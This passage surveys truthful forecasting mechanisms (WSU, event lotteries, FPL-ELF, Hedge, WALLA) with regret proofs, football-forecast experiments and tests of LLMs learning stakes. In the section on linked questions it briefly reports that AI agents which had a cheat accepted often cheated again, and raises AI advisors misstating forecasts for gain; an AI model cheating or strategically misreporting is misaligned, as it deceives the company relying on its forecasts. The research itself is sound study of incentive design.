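The proof that WSU is no-regret takes only a few lines, and it turns on the fact that no weight can exceed 1. Take K advisors with equal starting weights of 1/K, and follow the one that turns out best in hindsight. After T questions its weight is 1/K times the product of all its factors 1 − ηLₜ. Since that weight is at most 1,

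(1/K) × Πₜ(1 − ηLₜ) ≤ 1, and so Σₜ ln(1 − ηLₜ) ≤ ln K.

For any x up to one half, ln(1 − x) is at least −x − x². That is why η may not exceed one half. Putting x = ηLₜ gives

−η Σₜ Lₜ − η² Σₜ Lₜ² ≤ ln K.

Now −Lₜ is the weighted average loss minus the best advisor's loss, so −Σₜ Lₜ is the regret R of a company that follows one advisor drawn at random according to the weights. Dividing by η and rearranging,

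R ≤ (ln K)/η + η Σₜ Lₜ² ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT,

because no Lₜ² exceeds 1. The term (ln K)/η is the price of learning slowly, and ηT is the price of overreacting to luck. They are equal at η = √(ln K / T), which gives

R ≤ 2√(T ln K).

As before, a company that pools the reports does at least as well. The argument holds however the advisors chose their reports. Because WSU is truthful, advisors that care only about their next weight report what they believe, so the bound also holds against their beliefs.

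For 10 advisors and 1,000 questions, η is 0.048 and the bound is about 96, or 0.096 per question. That is large compared with the loss of 0.25 for an advisor that always reports 0.5. Reducing the bound to 0.01 per question takes about 92,000 questions. A company with three advisors and one software update a week gets a first-year guarantee of 0.29 per question, which is worthless. Adding advisors has a comparatively small effect. Using 1,000 advisors instead of 10 would raise the bound over 1,000 questions from 96 to 166.

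The guarantee is pessimistic mostly because its last step replaces every Lₜ² by 1. In the running example, the relative losses after an outage are −0.19, −0.07 and 0.58, so their squares are at most 0.34. If the best advisor's loss typically differs from the average by 0.2, then Σₜ Lₜ² is about 40 over 1,000 questions, and raising η to 0.24 lowers the bound from 96 to about 19. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (Sadeghi and Fazel, 2023) proves a similarly tighter bound for WSU, in which the company's own total loss replaces T, so the regret is small when the questions are easy and everybody's losses are small.

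### How fast a bad advisor fades

The η that limits regret also determines how long an untrustworthy advisor keeps its influence. An advisor whose loss stays 0.1 above the weighted average loses half its weight after 69 questions at η = 0.1, and after about 144 at η = 0.048. Even if C were completely confident and wrong on every question, while A and B were completely confident and right, C's weight would take eight questions to fall from 0.2 to below 0.1 at η = 0.1. WSU suits a panel that answers many questions of modest importance. It works too slowly for emergencies, so a company that catches an advisor lying outright should remove it.

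Choosing η requires an estimate of the number of questions. If the company has no estimate, Freeman and colleagues suggest a standard trick. The company assumes there will be one question, then doubles the assumption each time it proves too low, resetting η and all the weights. This raises the bound to about 6.8 × √(T ln K), which is 328 for 10 advisors and 1,000 questions. With untrusted advisors, the resets are a worse problem, because each one erases the advisors' track records. After 512 questions, a known saboteur would be back at the starting weight of 1/K. A rough guess works better, since guessing four times too high or too low raises the original bound by only a quarter.

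### The football forecasts

Freeman and colleagues tested WSU on real forecasts from a public FiveThirtyEight contest in which visitors gave probabilities for American football games. They used the 2018–19 and 2019–20 seasons, each with 267 games. More than 15,000 people entered each year, but the experiments used only those who forecast every game, 302 in the first season and 375 in the second. For each panel size, the researchers sampled ten groups of forecasters and ran every algorithm 50 times on each group, measuring regret by squared loss.

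WSU and multiplicative weights did almost equally well, both when the algorithm followed one forecaster at random and when it pooled the reports. They also matched in a simulation with 50 advisors and 2,500 questions in which the better group of advisors changed halfway through. Rewarding truthful reports therefore doesn't seem to worsen performance relative to multiplicative weights. If anything, the comparison favors multiplicative weights, because both algorithms got the same reports, while in practice advisors might misreport under multiplicative weights. The forecasters were competing for places on the website's leaderboard and had never heard of either algorithm, so the experiment tests regret but not whether advisors would be more honest under WSU.

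Hedge, another classic rule, did better than both. It multiplies credit by e^(−η × loss), then divides by the total. Freeman and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Kivinen and Warmuth that, for squared loss, a company that pools its reports by Hedge can keep its regret to the order of ln K, however many questions it asks. With η = 0.5, the bound is 2 ln K, or 4.6 for ten advisors, compared with WSU's 96 over 1,000 questions.

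But Hedge also divides by a total, so it isn't truthful. In the example with nine rivals that report 0, an advisor that believes 0.5 should report about 0.62 under Hedge at η = 0.5. The fast learning that improves the bound also encourages exaggeration, though the distortion nearly disappears at slow rates. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) shows that standard algorithms are approximately truthful. According to Sadeghi and Fazel's summary of that result, a suitably tuned version of Hedge gives advisors no reason to stray from their beliefs by more than order 1/√T. But the regret bound at that setting is back to order √(T ln K), the same as WSU's.

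A designer can have exact honesty with WSU, or give up a little of it for faster learning. Freeman and colleagues asked whether some truthful algorithm could match Hedge's bound for squared loss, and three years later Sadeghi and Fazel still listed the question as open. One reason to prefer exact honesty is that it saves advisors effort, since an advisor under WSU can ignore what its rivals are likely to say. Under Hedge, a capable advisor can benefit, even if only slightly, from modelling its rivals.

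### When the company can ask only one advisor

So far every advisor has answered every question. That can be wasteful if each answer takes hours of paid research. Mortazavi and colleagues describe a forecasting agency that pays one forecaster a fixed sum, such as $1,000, to research a question and hears nothing from the others. The agency rewards accuracy with a better chance of getting the next commission. Learning theorists call this the bandit setting, after slot machines, because a player sees only the result of the lever they pull.

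In a pool, C's weight of 0.2 limits how far it can move any forecast. If the company instead consults one advisor at random, using the weights as probabilities, C's report is the whole forecast one time in five.

To update the weights, the company has to estimate losses it never saw. The usual method divides the consulted advisor's loss by its chance of being consulted, and records zero for every other advisor. If the company consults C with probability 0.2 and sees a loss of 0.81, it records 4.05. C's average recorded loss is then 0.2 × 4.05 = 0.81, which equals its actual loss. But for an advisor with a 0.01 chance of being consulted, the same loss would be recorded as 81, and WSU with η = 0.1 would give that advisor a negative weight.

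Freeman and colleagues' version for this setting, WSU-UX (the letters stand for "uniform exploration"), prevents that by choosing an advisor entirely at random a fraction γ of the time. No advisor's chance then falls below γ/K, so the recorded losses stay bounded. Advisors can't affect the random choices, so honesty remains optimal. The regret is at most

2(4T)^(2/3) × (K ln K)^(1/3).

For 10 advisors and 1,000 questions, this is about 1,430, more than the largest loss the company could suffer. Even over a million questions, it is 0.14 per question, compared with 0.003 for WSU when everyone reports. Another drawback, which regret doesn't show, is that γ is 0.18 at the recommended setting for 1,000 questions, so the company would still consult even a thoroughly discredited advisor about 18 times.

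On the football data, WSU-UX did only slightly worse than EXP3, the standard bandit algorithm, whose regret grows with √T and which does not guarantee honesty. That left open whether WSU-UX's regret really grows with T^(2/3) or the proof just gave a loose bound. Mortazavi and colleagues proved that it does grow that fast in the worst case. Their construction has two advisors. For the first 1% of the questions, one has a loss of 1 every time and the other a loss of 0, and for the remaining 99% they swap. The advisor that starts badly is better overall, but by the time of the swap its weight is tiny, and the few times it was consulted have produced enormous recorded losses.

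For settings of η and γ that are not plainly bad, the regret on this sequence is at least a constant times each of three quantities: 1/η for slow learning, ηTK/γ for the noise in those recorded losses, and γT for the random consultations. Their product is KT², whatever the values of η and γ, so at least one of them must be at least of order T^(2/3), and no choice of η and γ can give regret of a lower order.

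The higher regret came from the WSU-UX algorithm, however, and isn't necessary for honesty. Zimmert and Marinov (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Bandits*, fixed WSU-UX by multiplying the consulted advisor's loss by 1 − η/π̃ before recording it, where π̃ is the advisor's chance of being consulted. If η is 0.01 and the chance is 0.02, only half the loss counts. This discount works because it roughly corrects the error in WSU's straight-line approximation to Hedge, which is small for small losses but large when a rarely consulted advisor's loss is greatly scaled up. The update is still linear in the advisor's loss, so honesty is still optimal, and the regret falls to the order of √(KT ln K).

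They also found a method, LB-Prod, that needs no magnified losses or forced random consultations. The consulted advisor pays for the loss it actually had, and the rule shares out that payment so that heavier advisors get more. Suppose the company consults C, whose loss is 0.81, with η = 0.1. C falls from 0.2 to 0.1855, while A rises to 0.5107 and B to 0.3038. Even a good advisor loses a little weight whenever the company consults it and its forecast is less than perfect. If the company had consulted A instead, whose loss is 0.04, A would have fallen to 0.4993. Bad advisors lose more each time, so over many questions weight still shifts toward the better ones. The regret is of order √(KT ln T). A third algorithm, TS-Prod, removes the logarithm, and when one advisor is consistently better than the rest, TS-Prod's regret grows only with ln T.

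Learning from one truthful advisor at a time is therefore no harder, in order of magnitude, than the ordinary bandit problem. Zimmert and Marinov left open what happens when advisors look beyond the next question. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025) note in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* that WSU has the same gap, because its regret bound against advisors' beliefs covers only myopic advisors. They add that this is especially a problem when the prize comes at the end.

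### Choosing a panel

Instead of asking one advisor or pooling them all, a company can ask a small panel. The Metaculus results for teams of bots gave a reason to want one. Sadeghi and Fazel study a company that picks m advisors out of K for each question. The company may value the panel by its members' average accuracy. If it needs only one good answer from the panel, they take the panel's value to be 1 minus the product of its members' losses.

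The obvious approach is to run WSU with each possible panel treated as a single advisor. This is truthful, but choosing 5 advisors from 100 requires a weight for each of about 75 million panels.

For average accuracy, a method that needs less computation adds up each advisor's past losses, adds random noise, and picks the m advisors with the lowest totals. This method makes advisors only approximately honest, and Sadeghi and Fazel can guarantee that for Laplace noise, which has fairly heavy tails, but not for noise that follows a bell curve. With Laplace noise of scale η, an advisor's best report lies within 2/(η − 2) of its belief. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Over a football season of 284 games, with 5 places on the panel, the recommended noise allows a gap between report and belief of up to 0.16 with 20 candidates and 0.26 with 100.

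Their other method, which is exactly truthful, runs m copies of WSU, one for each seat. The first copy picks an advisor, and each later copy learns from how much its pick adds to the advisors already seated. The method also works when one good answer is enough, although in that case the company can only hope to match a fraction of the best panel's value, about 63% in the worst case. For average accuracy, its regret bound is roughly √m times the noisy method's.

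Sadeghi and Fazel tested both methods on FiveThirtyEight's 2022–23 contest, using forecasts from the 274 of 9,982 participants who had forecast all 284 games. They sampled groups of 20 and 100 and picked panels of five. To imitate strategic reporting under the noisy method, they shifted each forecast by a random amount within the range the theory allows. The two methods ended with much the same regret, so the extra factor of √m did not appear in practice.

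## How to keep advisors honest when they plan ahead

Under WSU, an advisor that cares only about its weight on the next question does best by reporting its belief. But many advisors will have reason to look further ahead. For instance, if the company renews one advisor's contract at the end of the year, the firm behind A may judge every report by its effect on the renewal.

### Why picking the top scorer corrupts reports

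Awarding the contract to the advisor with the highest total score can give advisors a reason to misreport their beliefs. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* gives an example in which an event has a true probability of 0.5, and Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, each with a loss of 0.01. Alice's loss is 0.25 either way, so she can never win, although her forecast is exactly right. If she reports 1 instead, she beats Bob whenever the event happens, which raises her chance of winning from 0 to 0.5.

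Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 basketball forecasting contest on the data-science site Kaggle, said afterwards that he had modeled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. Witkowski and colleagues point out that such tactics distort the forecasts and divert contestants' effort from predicting the events to outguessing one another.

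*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) showed that the problem need not fade over many questions, contrary to a common belief that it would as luck averaged out. In the paper's counterexample, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event and the rest know nothing. For example, if the likelier outcome always has probability 0.9 and the rivals always report 0.5, each rival's loss is 0.25 per question. If the informed forecaster is honest, its loss is 0.01 when the likelier outcome occurs and 0.81 when it doesn't, so it stays ahead as long as fewer than 30% of the questions go the unlikely way. If it reports 0.7 instead, its losses are 0.09 and 0.49, and it stays ahead as long as fewer than 40% do. Over 12 questions, this hedge raises its chance of winning from 97.4% to 99.6%.

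The 30% and 40% limits are the same for any number of questions, so hedging still helps in a long contest, though less as the contest gets longer. Hedging also means the company gets a report of 0.7 from an advisor whose own estimate is 0.9. A forecaster who is behind has the opposite incentive, to exaggerate and hope for luck. Monroe and colleagues also found that two contestants will report almost honestly if both have a real chance of winning and each is unsure enough about the other's reports. But this condition tends to fail in long contests, because the scores of a better and a worse forecaster drift apart.

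### What an advisor can gain under WSU

WSU doesn't pick a single winner, and an advisor that wants a high expected weight later has much less to gain from lying, though it can still gain something. In an example from Freeman and colleagues, advisors A and B each have a weight of 0.5. On the first question, A believes the probability is 0.7 and B reports 0.4. On the second, A believes it is 0.6 and B reports 0. A cares only about its weight after both questions.

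The weight that passes between two advisors under WSU is proportional to the product of their weights, which is largest when the weights are equal. A expects to win a lot from B on the second question, so it would like to arrive there with the weights still close to even. It can help this along by reporting a little nearer to B on the first question, which makes the first bet smaller. If A is honest, its expected final weight is

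0.5 + 0.1125η − 0.00188η³.

If A reports 0.699 instead of 0.7, it loses 0.00000025η on the first question and gains about 0.0000113η³ on the second, so the lie gives A a net gain when η exceeds about 0.15. Freeman and colleagues give the threshold as 0.07 because of an error in one coefficient. At smaller values of η, A can still gain from a smaller lie. When η is at its maximum of 0.5, A's best report is about 0.694, which gains it four millionths of the total weight.

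Freeman and colleagues left open whether other cases give larger gains. They still expected WSU to work better in practice than the fully truthful alternative they had at the time, even with advisors that plan ahead. That judgment assumes advisors value weight for its own sake. If the contract goes to whichever advisor has the most weight in December, WSU becomes a contest for the top score, and Alice's problem comes back.

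### Event lotteries

Witkowski and colleagues solve the problem of the single prize by holding a lottery on every question. Each lottery awards one point, and with K advisors, advisor i wins it with probability

fᵢ = (1/K) × (1 + sᵢ − the average score of the others).

These probabilities are the payouts under Kilgour and Gerchak's rule when everyone stakes 1/K. After the last question, the advisor with the most points gets the prize. The method is usually called ELF, for "event lotteries", though Witkowski and colleagues' 2021 paper calls it I-ELF.

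In the example with Alice, Bob and Charlie, an honest report gives Alice a 0.387 chance of winning the point, whatever happens. Bob and Charlie each have an average chance of 0.307. If Alice reports 1 instead, her average chance falls to 0.303.

Honesty is also best over many questions. Suppose the points for all but one question are already settled. Winning the remaining point never hurts an advisor, and a rival winning it never helps. By the advisor's own belief, an honest report maximizes its chance of winning the point and minimizes each rival's. This is true however the other points were awarded, so the advisor has no reason to hedge when ahead or gamble when behind.

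A contest needs some randomness to make honesty strictly better than every alternative. Witkowski and colleagues prove this by showing that a deterministic rule has only K possible winners but infinitely many possible reports, so some lies must lead to the same result as the truth.

ELF's drawback is that it adds a lot of randomness. Suppose one of ten advisors is perfect and the other nine are always completely wrong. The perfect advisor wins each point with probability 0.2, and each of the others wins it with probability 0.089. After one question, there is an 80% chance that one of the nine is in the lead. Frongillo and colleagues show that ELF needs on the order of K log K questions to reliably pick a good advisor among K advisors, and that no symmetric, truthful method that awards one point per question independently can do better. If advisors did not behave strategically, on the order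 of log K questions would be enough.

The table below shows how many questions their formulas give for a 95% chance of picking an advisor whose average squared distance from the true probabilities is within 0.1 of the best advisor's. The last column is for Hedge, which the next part of this section covers.

| Advisors | Top score, if all were honest | ELF | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 820 | 5,100 | 96,000 |
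| 10 | 1,060 | 30,000 | 120,000 |
| 100 | 1,520 | 444,000 | 166,000 |

These numbers are sufficient but may be much higher than necessary. Even so, a company with three advisors and one question a week would have to wait almost a century for ELF's guarantee to apply.

A company that wants forecasts all year, not just a winner in December, can rerun the whole contest before each question and follow whoever wins. Plain ELF fails badly at this. When one of two advisors is perfectly right and the other perfectly wrong, ELF gives the point to the right one with certainty. If the advisors take turns being right, the company keeps switching to the one that is about to be wrong, and its regret is a quarter of the number of questions. ELF-X, Freeman and colleagues' version, instead uses the payouts of a WSWM with equal stakes, so it subtracts the average score of all the advisors, including the one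 being scored. In the same case, the right advisor wins the point with probability 0.75 and the wrong one with probability 0.25.

ELF-X is truthful for forward-looking advisors, but Freeman and colleagues could not prove that it is no-regret. In the football experiments, ELF-X did worse than WSU, especially on large panels, though its regret per game seemed to shrink over time, most clearly with five forecasters.

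### Settling for almost honest reports

Frongillo and colleagues took a different route and accepted small lies. They studied Follow the Regularized Leader, a family of learning algorithms that choose the weights π to maximize

η Σᵢ πᵢSᵢ − R(π),

where Sᵢ is advisor i's total score so far and R is a penalty that grows as the weights become more unequal. Without the penalty, all the weight would go to the top scorer. If R is Σᵢ πᵢ ln πᵢ, the result is Hedge.

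The penalty limits how much any single report can matter. Under Hedge with η = 0.1 and equal starting weights, Alice's honest report gives her a weight of 0.337 after the first question. If she reports 1, her expected weight is 0.331, so she no longer gains by reporting an extreme value.

More generally, with everything that happens on the other questions held fixed, including later ones, an advisor's expected weight rises as its report approaches a certain value and falls beyond it. That value depends on the rest of the history, but for η below one quarter it always lies within 4η of the advisor's belief. A report more than 4η from the belief is therefore "dominated", meaning that some other report gives a higher expected weight whatever happens on the other questions. The company only has to assume that advisors avoid dominated reports, not that they find their best strategy. It also doesn't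 need to know which future question an advisor has in mind.

With η = √(ln K / 10T), regret against the advisors' actual beliefs is at most

2√(10 T ln K).

With 10 advisors and 1,000 questions, this keeps every undominated report within 0.06 of the advisor's belief. The bound on total regret is about 303, or 0.3 per question, which is three times WSU's bound. With 100,000 questions, every undominated report is within 0.006 of the advisor's belief, and the regret bound falls to 0.03 per question.

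An advisor may still waste effort looking for a profitable small lie. A lower η makes the search less rewarding but slows learning. The proof also treats the rivals' reports as fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover an advisor that changes its later answers in response to a rival's earlier ones. Frongillo and colleagues expect the result to extend to such advisors.

### A lottery of penalties

Komiyama and colleagues found the first mechanism that is both exactly truthful for forward-looking advisors and provably no-regret. They call it FPL-ELF because it treats the randomness of an event lottery as the noise in Follow the Perturbed Leader, a classic learning method that adds noise to each advisor's record and follows the advisor whose noisy record is best.

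Before each new question, the company goes back over every past question and does the following:

1. It picks one advisor at random as the candidate, with equal chances for all.
2. It gives the candidate a penalty point with probability ½ + ¼ × the candidate's loss on that question. Nobody else can get one.

It then follows the advisor with the fewest penalty points, using a tiny random number to break ties.

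After the outage, A has a 0.170 chance of getting the penalty point, B has a 0.180 chance, and C has a 0.234 chance. The chance that nobody gets it is 0.416. An honest report minimizes an advisor's expected loss and therefore its chance of a penalty. The rest of the argument is the same as for ELF.

Komiyama and colleagues use penalties rather than prizes because penalties make the leader change less often, which reduces regret. A leader can lose its place only when the company draws it as the candidate, which happens one time in K. If the points were prizes, the leader would be at risk every time the company drew another advisor.

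The strict incentive for honesty depends on redrawing the penalty points for past questions. Suppose the company kept its old draws, and C had 12 penalty points to A's 4 with five questions left. C could not catch up, so it would lose nothing by lying. When the company redraws every point each time, any past question may decide the result, so C always has something to lose. Redrawing doesn't change any advisor's chance of being in front on a given question, so the expected regret stays the same.

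Letting every advisor risk a penalty on every question, with a separate draw for each, would reduce noise, but Komiyama and colleagues prove that it would also give advisors a reason to misreport. An advisor would then care whether it did badly at the same time as its rival, and could gain by shading its report towards the outcome on which the rival would do badly. With a single candidate, only one advisor's loss counts in any draw, so this incentive never arises.

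When all advisors report, the regret is of order √(TK) × log T. The log factor is probably a by-product of the proof, but Komiyama and colleagues suspect that no exactly truthful mechanism can avoid √(TK). The bound has little practical use, because with ten advisors a central estimate in the proof applies only once there are about 1.8 million questions.

Suppose A, B and C repeat their losses from the outage every week for a year. Under the lottery with the proven regret bound, C, which loses 0.81 each time, would still have roughly a 13% chance of being in front at the end. Starting from equal weights, WSU with η = 0.1 would cut C's weight to about 1%, and ELF-X would put its chance below 1%. So on this panel, the lottery with the proven bound is much slower to discard a bad advisor than ELF-X, which has no proven bound.

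If the company can ask only one advisor per question, it sets aside a random fraction (K/T)^(1/3) of the questions for exploration. It asks a randomly chosen advisor each of those questions, and only those questions enter the penalty lottery. On the rest, it follows the advisor with the fewest points. This version is also exactly truthful, and its regret is of order T^(2/3) × K^(1/3) × log T. With 10 advisors and 1,000 questions, it would use about 215 questions for exploration. Paying a second, randomly chosen advisor on every question would bring the regret back to order √(TK) × log T, at twice the cost.

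### Exact or approximate honesty

| | Hedge (approximate) | FPL-ELF (exact) |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Any report more than 4η from the advisor's belief is dominated | The honest report is the only best one |
| Regret if all advisors report | At most 2√(10 T ln K) | Order √(TK) × log T |
| Regret if one advisor reports | No bound proved | Order T^(2/3) × K^(1/3) × log T |
| Growth with the number of advisors | √(ln K) | √K |
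| Assumptions about beliefs | Questions are independent, and rivals' reports don't change an advisor's mind | Questions are independent, but an advisor may think that a rival knows more about any one of them |

For most companies, Hedge with a small η looks like the better choice. A lie of a few hundredths does little harm to a pooled forecast, while the noise in FPL-ELF leaves bad advisors with influence for years. FPL-ELF makes more sense where advisors are good at finding small advantages and would spend substantial resources looking for them. Neither restrains an advisor willing to give up all its future influence for one decision. Both also depend on something still being at stake after the last question, so the company should always have a later selection to make.

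FPL-ELF appears to have no direct successor yet, and Komiyama and colleagues' conjecture about √(TK) still seems open. *WOMAC* (2025) proposes another mechanism for prediction competitions.

### When questions are linked

The exact guarantees of ELF, ELF-X and FPL-ELF over many questions depend on an assumption that Witkowski and colleagues call belief independence. Each advisor must believe that the outcome of a question and its rivals' reports on that question are independent of the outcomes and reports for other questions. Within a single question, the advisor may believe that the outcome and its rivals' reports are related in any way.

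Suppose the company uses ELF, and three software updates share the same new component, so either all three cause an outage or none does. A puts the chance of outages at 0.5 and knows that B, its only rival, will report 0.9 for each update. If A honestly reports 0.5, it wins each point with probability 0.38 if there are outages and 0.78 if there are none. The contest is therefore closer if there are outages, and a slightly better chance at each point improves A's chance of winning more when the contest is close. This gives A a reason to report a probability above 0.5. If it gives the same report for all three updates, its best choice is 0.56, which raises its chance of winning from 60.0% to 60.3%. With nine linked updates, its best report would be 0.65.

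Komiyama and colleagues describe a case that is harder to avoid. An advisor thinks its rival will be either good on every question or bad on every question. It can only win if the rival is bad, so it chooses its report on the first question as if it knew the rival was bad. This can happen even when the outcomes aren't linked. The advisor only has to be unsure how good its rival is, as almost any advisor on a new panel would be.

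AI advisors have plenty of reasons to see such links. Two models with similar training data may repeat each other's mistakes, and in Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen a cheat accepted often cheated again on a new problem. Nobody seems to have measured whether AI advisors notice these patterns and use them to misstate their forecasts. The gains in the example are small, but they grow with the number of linked questions.

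Witkowski and colleagues have a second mechanism that stays truthful however the questions are linked. It draws one past question at random and awards the prize by a single lottery on that question. An advisor's chance of winning is its average chance over all the questions, so it can't gain by trading one off against another. However, with K advisors, even a perfect one has at most a 2/K chance of winning. A company could use these average chances as weights. If A, B and C kept repeating their losses from the outage, their weights would stay at 0.48, 0.42 and 0.10. Such weights may be acceptable for a panel of three, but with ten advisors the best one could never have a weight above 0.2.

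A company could also combine the two methods by grouping obviously linked questions, drawing one from each group after the advisors report, and running ELF on only the drawn questions. In the example with three updates, A's best report would be 0.5 again. Grouping doesn't help with doubts about a rival's skill, because those doubts link every question to every other. It also leaves fewer questions to learn from, although linked questions carry less information anyway. Witkowski and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, where every question is a copy of the first, no mechanism can reliably find the best advisor, however many questions the company asks.

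## How to let each advisor stake more on the questions it knows best

Every method so far gives an advisor one weight for all questions, which works badly if the advisor's skill varies by subject. Suppose C has an average loss of 0.05 on medical questions and 0.35 on legal ones, while A has 0.20 on both. If half the questions are medical and half are legal, both advisors average 0.20, and WSU leaves their relative weights roughly where they started, so C has too little influence on medical questions and too much on legal ones.

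The company could keep separate weights for each subject, but then it learns more slowly. With 10 advisors and 1,000 questions spread evenly over ten subjects, WSU's bound on average regret rises from 0.096 to about 0.30. The company also can't see what an advisor knows about a particular question, such as whether it has found a relevant document, but the advisor may know. Another approach is therefore to let each advisor choose its stake on every question and use the stakes as weights in the pool.

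### Why the WSWM gets only an all-or-nothing answer

Write m for an advisor's stake, s for its score, M₋ for the total the others stake and b₋ for their wager-weighted average score. The advisor's net gain under the WSWM is

m × M₋/(m + M₋) × (s − b₋).

The first part of this expression always grows with m. If the others stake 1 between them and the advisor expects to beat their average by 0.06, it expects to gain 0.0064 by staking 0.12, 0.03 by staking 1 and 0.055 by staking 10. It should therefore stake as much as the rules allow, and so should an advisor that expects to be ahead by only 0.001. One that expects to be slightly behind should stake nothing. The company can tell from the stakes whether each advisor expects to beat the others' average, but not by how much. Luo and colleagues add that such a coarse signal is a poor guide for a model still learning how to stake.

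### A charge that grows faster than the stake

WALLA, their alternative, changes the net gain to

m × (s − b₋ − c₃m),

where c₃ is a positive constant that the company chooses. The baseline b₋ leaves out the advisor's own report and stake. The term c₃m² is a charge on staking, and doubling the stake quadruples it.

The advisor's report affects only its own score s, so under a strictly proper scoring rule it does best by reporting its belief, regardless of its stake or what the others do. This holds even if the advisor changed its belief after seeing the others' reports, which is not true in the WSWM.

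Now take an advisor that expects to beat the baseline by an amount a. Its expected gain is ma − c₃m², which is highest at

m = a/(2c₃),

or at zero if a is negative. With a = 0.06 and c₃ = 0.25, the best stake is 0.06/0.5 = 0.12, and the expected gain is 0.12 × 0.06 − 0.25 × 0.0144 = 0.0036. A stake of 0.24 would bring the expected gain down to zero, and a stake of 0.5 would turn it into a loss of 0.0325.

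Suppose C stakes this 0.12 on the software question, A expects an advantage of 0.01 and stakes 0.02, and B expects to be behind and stakes nothing. With the same reports as before, the pooled forecast is (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.1)/0.14 = 0.20, compared with 0.60 using the weights from past performance.

Whether C's stake reflects its skill depends on how C arrived at its 0.06. The formula uses an expectation over both the outcome and the others' reports, so an advisor has to consider that its rivals may know something it doesn't. A stubborn advisor that ignores this possibility never expects to do worse than the others. Under WALLA's simpler variant, it expects an advantage equal to the average squared distance between its belief and their reports. If A, B and C all reasoned this way, and each took the others' stakes to be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their best stakes would be 0.44, 0.20 and 0.80. C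 would stake the most simply because it disagrees the most. Stakes track skill only if advisors have learned from experience how often they beat the others.

### Two baselines and a subsidy

Luo and colleagues offer two versions of the baseline. WALLA I averages the other advisors' scores, while WALLA II pools their reports and scores the pooled forecast. With stakes of 0.5 and 0.3 for A and B, C's baseline after an outage is 0.915 under WALLA I. Under WALLA II it is 0.924, because A and B's pooled forecast of 0.725 scores higher than their individual forecasts do on average.

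The gap of 0.009 is the same if there is no outage. Under WALLA I, C could therefore report 0.725 with a small stake and profit whatever happens, which is the same arbitrage as in the WSWM. WALLA II prevents this but gives up normality. Suppose you believe 0.5, one rival reports 1 with a stake of 1, and another reports 0 with a stake of 2. Their pooled report is 0.33. If the first rival moves to 0.5, you would consider that report more accurate, but the pool drops to 0.17 and becomes easier for you to beat because the rivals' errors no longer offset each other. WALLA II still looks like the better choice for untrusted advisors, since WALLA I lets them profit without knowing anything.

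Neither version is budget-balanced, so the operator may have to add money. With scores between 0 and 1, the deficit on one question can't exceed 1/(4c₃), which is 1 when c₃ = 0.25, however many advisors take part. The deficit gets that high only if a perfect advisor stakes 2 and its rivals stake next to nothing and are completely wrong. The perfect advisor then gains 2 × (1 − 0 − 0.5) = 1.

A larger c₃ lowers the bound on the operator's worst-case deficit, but it shrinks every advisor's best stake and expected gain from honest reporting in the same proportion, so the weights in the pool don't change. In effect, c₃ sets the size of the currency unit. The operator needs a separate rule for when only one advisor stakes anything, because there are then no other advisors to average for the baseline.

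### Teaching a model what to stake

Luo and colleagues tested WALLA with four small open models: Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion), Aloe (8 billion, a version of Llama 3 trained further on medicine) and BioMistral (7 billion, trained on biomedical texts). They left the models unchanged and used the probabilities each model assigned to the possible answers as its forecast. They attached a small neural network with two hidden layers to each model. This network takes the model's internal state after the question as input and outputs a stake.

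Training each network requires only its own model's results. If the model staked 0.12 and gained 0.0204, with c₃ = 0.25, then its advantage over the baseline was 0.0204/0.12 + 0.25 × 0.12 = 0.20. In hindsight, its best stake was 0.20/0.5 = 0.40. The researchers trained all the networks at once, each to predict its model's best stake in hindsight. No model had to share its internal state or private documents with the others or with the operator.

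This training target makes the stakes too high. For example, a model might be ahead by 0.3 half the time and behind by 0.3 the other half, with no way to tell in advance. Its expected advantage is zero, so it should stake nothing. But with c₃ = 0.5, the value in the experiments, the best stakes in hindsight are 0.3 and 0, and a network trained on squared error learns their average, 0.15. The model then loses about 0.011 per question to the charge. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their target pushes losing stakes toward zero only weakly, but they consider this an advantage because it keeps models participating.

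### When one copy has the evidence

The cleanest test used identical copies of one model, Aloe. For each yes-or-no question from PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, only one randomly chosen copy received the relevant abstract. Aloe on its own answered 87.6% correctly with the abstract and 63.1% without it. Because the choice was random, all the copies had the same skill in the long run, so a rule based on overall track records would have given them close to equal weights.

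BayesX, a synthetic dataset the researchers built, makes the task harder because its evidence reduces confidence. The starting probability is 0.1 or 0.9, and the evidence tends to move the correct probability toward 0.5. If the starting probability is 0.9 and the evidence is nine times as likely when the event will not happen as when it will, the correct probability is exactly 0.5. A copy of Gemma 2 that doesn't see the evidence still leans toward 0.9, so it looks more certain than a copy that does.

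The table compares WALLA with equal weights, weights based on each model's confidence, and stacking, in which one central network uses the internal states of all the models to set the weights. Regret here is the pool's squared error minus that of the best copy on each question. The BayesX error measures how far the pool is from the correct probability, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Both are multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

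| | PubMedQA accuracy, 4 copies | PubMedQA regret, 4 copies | PubMedQA regret, 12 copies | BayesX error, 4 copies | BayesX error, 12 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 71.7% | 20.8 | 27.3 | 25.6 | 48.7 |
| Confidence weights | 79.2% | 13.6 | 18.1 | 61.4 | 70.8 |
| Central stacking | 87.8% | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| WALLA I | 87.0% | 5.2 | 12.1 | 2.2 | 12.6 |
| WALLA II | 86.7% | 5.5 | 8.5 | 2.2 | 13.2 |

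With four copies, WALLA nearly matched stacking without access to the internals of anyone else's model. Its accuracy was 87.0%, against 71.7% for equal weights, which is the best evidence that stakes can give a company information that track records can't. On BayesX, confidence weighting did worse than equal weights because it ranked the informed copy last on every question.

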